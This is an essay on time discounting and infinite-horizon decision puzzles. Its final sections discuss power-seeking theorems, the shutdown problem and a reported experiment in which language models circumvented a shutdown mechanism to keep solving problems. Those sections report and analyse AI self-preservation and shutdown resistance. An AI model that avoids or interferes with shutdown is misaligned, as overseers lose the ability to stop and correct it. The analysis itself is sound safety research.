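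Hutter gives an example in which the agent has to work before it can rest. After s days of work in a row, it can take s^2 days of holiday, and only holidays bring a reward. If the agent will live for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Repeatedly working for 2 days and resting for 4 would give it only about 73 days of holiday. With 10,100 days to live, it should work for the first 100. The longer the agent expects to live, the later it starts its holiday, and if it plans for an unlimited life it works forever.

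### The ever-better wine

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a similar puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. A bottle of EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever, so when should its owner drink it? If there is no limit to how good the wine can get, the owner cannot settle for nearly the best, because drinking it on any date is far worse than drinking it on some later one.

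Discounting sets a date for drinking the wine only if the wine improves slowly enough. If its quality starts at zero and rises by 1 unit a year, an owner with γ = 0.99 should drink it after about 100 years. If its quality instead starts above zero and grows by 2% a year, each year of waiting multiplies the discounted value by 1.02 × 0.99, or about 1.01, so the owner never drinks it.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe a crueller version in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. A man in Purgatory can spend tomorrow in Hell in exchange for two days in Heaven, after which he returns to Purgatory forever. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts the same offer each day and so spends eternity in Hell.

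They reject two replies. One is to exclude such cases from decision theory, for example by capping how good an outcome can be. They consider this ad hoc and would accept it only as a last resort. The other is that each of the man's choices is rational but the whole sequence is not. They answer that people face one decision at a time, so a rule about whole sequences gives the man no reason to refuse any particular deal.

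The paper's own answer depends on whether the man can bind himself. If he can commit to a fixed number of deals, he might choose 1,000, which means 1,000 days in Hell and then 2,000 in Heaven. There is no best number, since one more deal is always better, but any number is better than accepting deals forever. He needs commitment even though his preferences stay the same, unlike a present-biased agent, which needs it because its preferences will change.

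Discounting would also get him out of Hell, but if he were patient he would suffer for a long time first. If a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Purgatory 0 and a day in Hell −1, he should accept two deals when his daily discount factor γ is 0.9. When γ is 0.999, he should accept 203, and so spend 203 days in Hell before his 406 days in Heaven.

A puzzle of this kind can arise without a long wait. Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a bank that makes infinitely many offers between 12:00 and 1:00, at ever shorter intervals. Each time, the customer receives ten numbered roubles and burns the one with the lowest number in the pile. Each offer adds nine roubles to the pile, but every rouble eventually becomes the lowest-numbered one and is burned, so none are left at 1:00. Discounting for delay would hardly help, because the whole series takes only an hour.

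### Large sacrifices for small permanent gains

Even when a patient agent has a best plan, that plan may require a large immediate loss. To an agent with discount factor γ, a gain of 0.01 at every later step is worth 0.01γ/(1−γ) now, which is 0.09 at γ = 0.9, 0.99 at γ = 0.99 and 9.99 at γ = 0.999. An agent with γ = 0.999 would therefore accept an immediate loss of 9.9 in exchange for a gain of 0.01 at every later step.

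The calculation depends heavily on the gain lasting. At γ = 0.999, half of the gain's present value comes from rewards more than 690 steps away. A 0.1% chance at each step that the gain ends for good lowers that value from 9.99 to 4.99. A forecast error of one part in a thousand can therefore change whether the sacrifice is worthwhile. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the same risk reduces the value by only about 1%.

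Sacrifices can also add up. Suppose the agent can give up 9 at every step, each time gaining another 0.01 per step forever. At γ = 0.999 it accepts every offer, since the discounted gain exceeds the sacrifice by 0.99. For the first 900 steps, the agent gives up more at each step than it receives. It takes about 1,800 steps to recover its total losses, and if it stops existing before then, it would have done better to refuse every offer.

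### Saving too much

A family with an income of £500 would save about £300 under Ramsey's undiscounted savings rule. A simpler model shows how the result depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose a family has 1,000 units of wealth, earns 5% a year on whatever it doesn't spend, and gets a yearly benefit equal to the logarithm of its spending. Its best plan is to spend a share 1−γ of its wealth each year. It could instead spend 47.6 units every year without its wealth shrinking.

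| Annual γ | Spending in the first year | Years until spending exceeds 47.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 40 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 41 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 81 |

At γ = 0.999, the family spends less for 81 years than it could have spent every year from the start. If each generation lasts 30 years, two whole generations live poorly so that later ones can be rich. At γ = 1, the family has no best plan, because spending a smaller share always leads to higher spending from some date onwards, but if the share is zero, nobody ever spends anything.

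Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming that utility has a highest attainable level, so further saving can achieve less and less as a family approaches it. In a 1965 model of economic growth, Koopmans instead assumed that extra capital becomes less productive as a country accumulates more of it. He found a best path when every generation's average utility counts equally, but none when later generations count for more. Giving every person the same weight leads to the second case if the population is growing, because each generation as a whole then counts for more than the one before.

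The high saving that patience implies is harder to defend when the savers and the beneficiaries are different people. Someone who saves too much at thirty may enjoy the money at seventy, but in the table, the people who spend 1 unit a year will be dead when their descendants spend 50. Those who reject pure time preference have to either explain why this is fair or reject the forecast that makes saving so productive.

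### Regret over self-denial

Behavioural research usually treats lack of self-control as the problem, but people also regret having been too strict with themselves. In *Repenting Hyperopia*, Kivetz and Keinan (2006) use the medical term for long-sightedness to mean giving up too much enjoyment for the sake of the future. They found that regret about choosing work over pleasure grew over time, while regret about choosing pleasure over work faded. They attribute this to guilt, which weakens with time, and to a growing feeling of having missed out.

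A student who spends every holiday revising might therefore feel virtuous at first but regret it years later. That regret may be misplaced, because the student may have forgotten how much the exams mattered or may take the resulting career for granted. Still, someone who wants to follow a long-run view of their life cannot assume it always favours work. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard has the same implication, since a person without present bias still chooses a pleasure when it outweighs its later drawbacks.

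### Equal treatment of endless generations

An agent that treats every generation equally cannot simply add up their wellbeing if the generations never end, because very different streams of wellbeing can have the same infinite total. Economists have therefore looked for another way to score such streams. Two conditions seem hard to give up:

- Swapping the wellbeing of two generations doesn't change the score.
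- If at least one generation is better off and none is worse off, the score rises. Economists call this strong Pareto.

Peter Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, showed that equal treatment and strong Pareto conflict with continuity, the requirement that small changes in a stream don't make its score jump. A simple version uses streams in which one generation has a wellbeing of 1 and all others have 0. Equal treatment gives all these streams the same score. As the generation with 1 moves further into the future, the stream matches the all-zero stream for more and more generations. Continuity then requires the all-zero stream to have that same score, but strong Pareto requires it to have a lower one.

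Basu and Mitra (2003), in *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with Intergenerational Equity*, proved that even without assuming continuity, no rule that gives every stream a number can satisfy both conditions. The result holds even if wellbeing can only be 0 or 1.

Suppose we list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and assign one to each generation. For any number r between 0 and 1, let stream A(r) give a wellbeing of 1 to each generation whose fraction is below r, and 0 to the others. Let B(r) be the same stream with one of the zeros raised to 1. By strong Pareto, B(r) scores higher than A(r), so there is a gap between their scores.

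For any number s larger than r, A(s) gives 1 to every generation that gets 1 in A(r) and to infinitely many others. If the extra generation in B(r) is not one of those others, we can swap it with one that is. The swap leaves the score of B(r) unchanged, and A(s) is better than the swapped version for some generations and worse for none. A(s) therefore scores higher than B(r), so the gap for s lies entirely above the gap for r.

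Each number r thus has its own gap, and no two gaps overlap. Every gap contains a fraction, so there must be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. But Georg Cantor proved that there are fewer fractions, so no such scoring rule exists.

An agent can still rank some streams without scoring them. One way is to compare their running totals at each date and prefer the stream whose total eventually stays ahead. Peter Vallentyne defended a principle for endless futures in 1993 and generalised its core idea with Shelly Kagan in 1997 (Vallentyne, 2001, *Infinity in ethics*). Comparing totals this way treats generations equally and satisfies strong Pareto, but it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if one stream runs 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and another runs 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on, the first is ahead by 1 after every odd step and behind by 1 after every even step, so neither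 stays ahead.

This method also does not solve the problem of endless waiting. In the task with reward (t+1)/(t+2), waiting one step longer always produces a total that eventually stays higher, so the agent still has no best time to act.

### Chichilnisky's compromise

Graciela Chichilnisky (1996), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Sustainable Development*, dropped the requirement to treat generations equally and required only that neither the present nor the distant future alone determine how streams of wellbeing are ranked. Exponential discounting makes the present what she calls a dictator: whenever one stream ranks strictly above another, there is a date after which no change to either stream can reverse the ranking. A rule that ranks streams only by their long-run level of wellbeing makes the future a dictator, because changes to any finite number of early generations have no effect on the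 ranking.

In its simplest form, her solution scores a stream as a discounted sum plus a fixed weight times the level that wellbeing approaches in the long run. A permanent loss then reduces the score by at least a fixed amount, however late it begins, and the people alive now also count.

An agent using this rule may still postpone forever. Suppose a town can pay 10 units once, in any year, to restore a lake that then brings 1 unit a year forever. With γ = 0.9, the later benefits are worth 9 in the year of the restoration, so the discounted sum falls by 1 if the town acts now and by γ^T if it acts in T years. The long-run level rises from 0 to 1 either way. If the long-run level has a weight of 1, the town's score is

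1 − 0.9^T.

The score is 0 for restoring the lake now, 0.65 for restoring it in 10 years and 0.99 for restoring it in 44. Waiting longer always raises the score, but never restoring the lake scores 0. Like the man in Purgatory, the town would have to commit to a date even though there is no best date.

### Adding outward in space and time

Totals up to a date don't help if infinitely many people are alive at the same time, as they would be in an infinitely large universe. Arntzenius, in *Utilitarianism, Decision Theory and Eternity* (2014), and Hayden Wilkinson, in *Infinite Aggregation* (2021), propose adding up value over growing regions of space and time. In a simple version, the agent totals the wellbeing in a region around some starting point, then expands the region. One world is better than another if, once the region is large enough, its total is always higher.

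Suppose planets stretch endlessly in both directions along a line. World A has one happy person on every planet, and World B has one on every second planet. Both contain infinitely many happy people, but within any large distance of any planet, A has about twice as many as B.

The drawback of adding outward is that moving people can change the ranking. Suppose a world has infinitely many happy people, each counting as 1, and infinitely many miserable people, each counting as −1. The total rises without limit if they live in the repeating order happy, happy, miserable, and falls without limit if the same people live in the repeating order happy, miserable, miserable. Anyone who adds outward has to accept this, but unlike spatial discounting, the method doesn't count anyone for less because of where they live.

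### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

An agent that maximises its long-run average reward instead of a discounted sum treats all steps equally, but it is indifferent to any finite early loss. Hutter points out that an agent could follow any policy for its first k steps and the best policy afterwards, and in simple environments its average would not change. For example, a reward of 0 for a million steps and then 1 forever has the same long-run average as a reward of 1 from the start.

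The average may also fail to converge. If an agent receives 1 for one step, 0 for the next two, 1 for the next four, 0 for the next eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

On Hutter's task of work and holidays, however, the average gives a sensible answer. An agent that works forever has an average of zero, but an agent can instead work for 1 day and rest for 1, work for 2 and rest for 4, work for 3 and rest for 9, and so on. By the end of the hundredth round, it has spent 98.5% of its life on holiday, and the share keeps rising towards 100%.

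An agent can make early losses count again by using Blackwell optimality. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is best for every discount factor between some threshold and 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The table shows three streams that an agent might choose between.

| Stream | First reward | Every later reward | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
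| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −100 | 1 | 1 |
| C | −100 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The average does not distinguish A from B, but a Blackwell-optimal agent chooses A over B because A is worth 100 more at every γ. It also chooses C over A. C is worth about 90 less than A at γ = 0.999, but it is worth more once 0.01γ/(1−γ) exceeds 100, at γ ≈ 0.9999. If the first loss in C were a million, the threshold would be closer to 1, but the agent would still choose C. Blackwell optimality therefore removes the average's indifference to early losses, but any permanent gain still outweighs any finite sacrifice.

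The existence of a single plan that is best for every discount factor γ near 1 also depends on the number of states being finite. In the task that pays (t+1)/(t+2) for acting at time t, the best time to act keeps getting later as γ rises, so no such plan exists.

### Small chances of enormous payoffs

A more patient agent also gives more weight to unlikely outcomes. A reward of 1 at every step is worth 1,000 at γ = 0.999, so a one-in-a-million chance of receiving it is worth 0.001. At γ = 0.999999999 the same chance is worth 1,000, and the agent would give up a guaranteed reward of 999 for that chance.

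Without discounting, a one-in-a-million chance of an endless reward has an infinite expected value, as does a 50% chance. An agent that compares only these values cannot tell which is better. If it instead compares expected total rewards up to each date, it will correctly prefer the 50% chance. But it will also prefer the one-in-a-million chance to any guaranteed finite reward, because the expected total eventually exceeds any finite number.

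Under expected utility theory, an agent should maximise the probability-weighted average value of the possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to this theory. Arntzenius and colleagues give an example that involves no delay. A lottery ticket is worth $1 with a chance of 1/8, $2 with a chance of 7/32, $4 with a chance of 21/128 and so on. Each prize is twice the previous one, and from the third onwards each is three quarters as likely as the previous one. The ticket's expected value is infinite, so under this theory someone who values money in proportion to its amount should pay any price for it, even though there is a 63% chance that it will be worth $8 or less.

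A second example shows how a series of good bets can guarantee a loss. Someone tosses a coin until it lands tails. The first bet pays $3 if that takes one toss. The second loses $4 if it takes one toss and pays $9 if it takes two. The third loses $10 if it takes two tosses and pays $21 if it takes three. Later bets follow the same pattern. The expected gains from the first three are $1.50, $0.25 and about $0.13, and every later bet is also favourable. But a person who takes them all always loses $1. If it takes two tosses, for example, they win $9 on the second bet and lose $10 on the third.

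Bounded rewards and a γ below 1 together prevent both problems. If no reward exceeds 1 and γ is 0.999, the whole future is worth at most 1,000, so an agent should never give up 1 unit of reward for a chance smaller than one in a thousand. The designer has to justify that limit, because an agent that ignores small chances may also ignore a real one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction.

### Patience and keeping options open

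Some researchers think that patience would make powerful AI systems more dangerous, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more time and resources. This is a case of instrumental convergence, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes as the idea that certain goals help achieve a very wide range of other goals. Survival is one such goal, because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue its other goals.

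Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, made part of this argument mathematical. They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to earn reward from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

power = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

V*(s) is the highest discounted sum of rewards the agent can earn from state s, and R(s) is the reward for already being there, which the agent cannot affect. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

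In their main example, an agent can go left, go right or shut down, and cannot reverse the choice. The room on the right has two states, and the agent can stay in either one. The room on the left also has two, but the agent can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the power of shutdown, of the left-hand state where the agent can stay, and of a state on the right.

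| γ | Shutdown | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

After shutdown, the agent receives one random reward forever, which averages 1/2. On the right, it can pick the better of two, which averages 2/3. A short-sighted agent has almost as much power on the left as on the right, because it cares mainly about the next step and can reach either state in one move. A patient agent has less power on the left, because it can occupy one of the states only every other step.

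Turner and colleagues then prove that going right is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going left, at every γ. If a reward function makes left better, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes right better. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right. Because the right-hand room has an extra option, some reward functions favour right without having a partner that favours left.

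This proof requires one set of options to contain an exact copy of the other, which Turner and colleagues say is a hard condition to satisfy. Their broader results assume that the agent maximises average reward. Such an agent ignores what happens on the way, so the copy only has to include the places where it could remain in the long run. Most reward functions then make it optimal to avoid a shutdown state, because shutdown is just one such place and the rest of the environment usually contains many. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who avoids the nearest ghost can still reach thousands of such places.

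The results for average reward do not fully extend to very patient agents that still discount. If an action gives an agent strictly more power at γ = 1, it also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But Turner and colleagues leave the relationship between optimal behavior at γ = 1 and just below it to later work. They conjecture that when γ is just below 1, optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems also cover only optimal agents in finite, fully observable environments.

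Greater patience changes the kind of power an agent seeks as well as the amount. According to *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), greedier agents might tend to gather short-term power and Blackwell-optimal agents long-term power. The paper also proves that at γ = 1, staying put gives an agent as much power as any move. Such an agent doesn't discount future reward, so any options it could reach now will be just as valuable if it reaches them later.

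### Thorstad's objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the mathematics but gives three reasons why it does not show that AI systems would disempower humanity. The first is that avoiding shutdown is different from seeking control over people. An agent with more power in Turner and colleagues' sense is better placed to achieve its goals, whether these are to harm people, save whales or drink green tea.

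His second objection uses an example called Dreamland, in which the designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but never leave it. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then make an agent harmless by offering it Dreamland. Someone might reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and shutdown. Thorstad sympathises with this reply, but points out that accepting it means giving up the method of counting states, on which the argument about shutdown depends.

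The third objection is that we can infer little about any particular agent by counting reward functions. An agent whose highest reward comes from shutting down will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its rewards would make it do something else. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that designers usually try to choose a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. We cannot use the theorems to determine how hard this is, because they treat all rearrangements of the rewards alike, while training makes some far more likely than others.

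### Patience and the off switch

Elliott Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, studies agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains the set-up. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
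- If it finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes it considers equally good.
- It predicts its own later choices and plans by working backwards from them.
- It cares about what happens, not about whether it has interfered with the button.

Thornley's first theorem is that an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press to the outcome it expects with one. An agent with the opposite preference will try to cause a press. He also proves that more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence whether the button is pressed.

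A simple calculation shows why patience matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 at every step while it is running and nothing after shutdown. There is a 10% chance that someone will press the button before the next step, and the agent can pay to remove this risk. If it faces no later risk, removing this one is worth

0.1 × γ/(1−γ),

which is 0.9 at γ = 0.9, 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. With γ = 0, the setting that MONA's training imitates, the agent would pay nothing. Lowering γ therefore weakens the incentive to interfere, but it also makes the agent worse at tasks with distant rewards.

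Patience increases this incentive only if the agent already prefers one outcome to the other. If the agent in the example valued shutdown as much as continuing, it would give up nothing to avoid shutdown at any γ. Thorstad raises a related possibility with the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it has found but drops it when he asks. The dog's general preference differs from its preference after a request. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. Thorstad notes that some solutions of this kind reject Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about interfering with the button, while others are compatible with it.

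Some language models have resisted shutdown in experiments, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with patience. Thorstad discusses a 2026 study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and continued to further problems in 88% to 95% of trials. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

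Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the models stopped resisting. This suggests that they may have been trying to finish their assigned task without understanding that the shutdown took priority. To test Thornley's result about patience, researchers would have to make the shutdown instruction clear, vary how much reward the model could still earn later, and measure how much it would give up to keep running.
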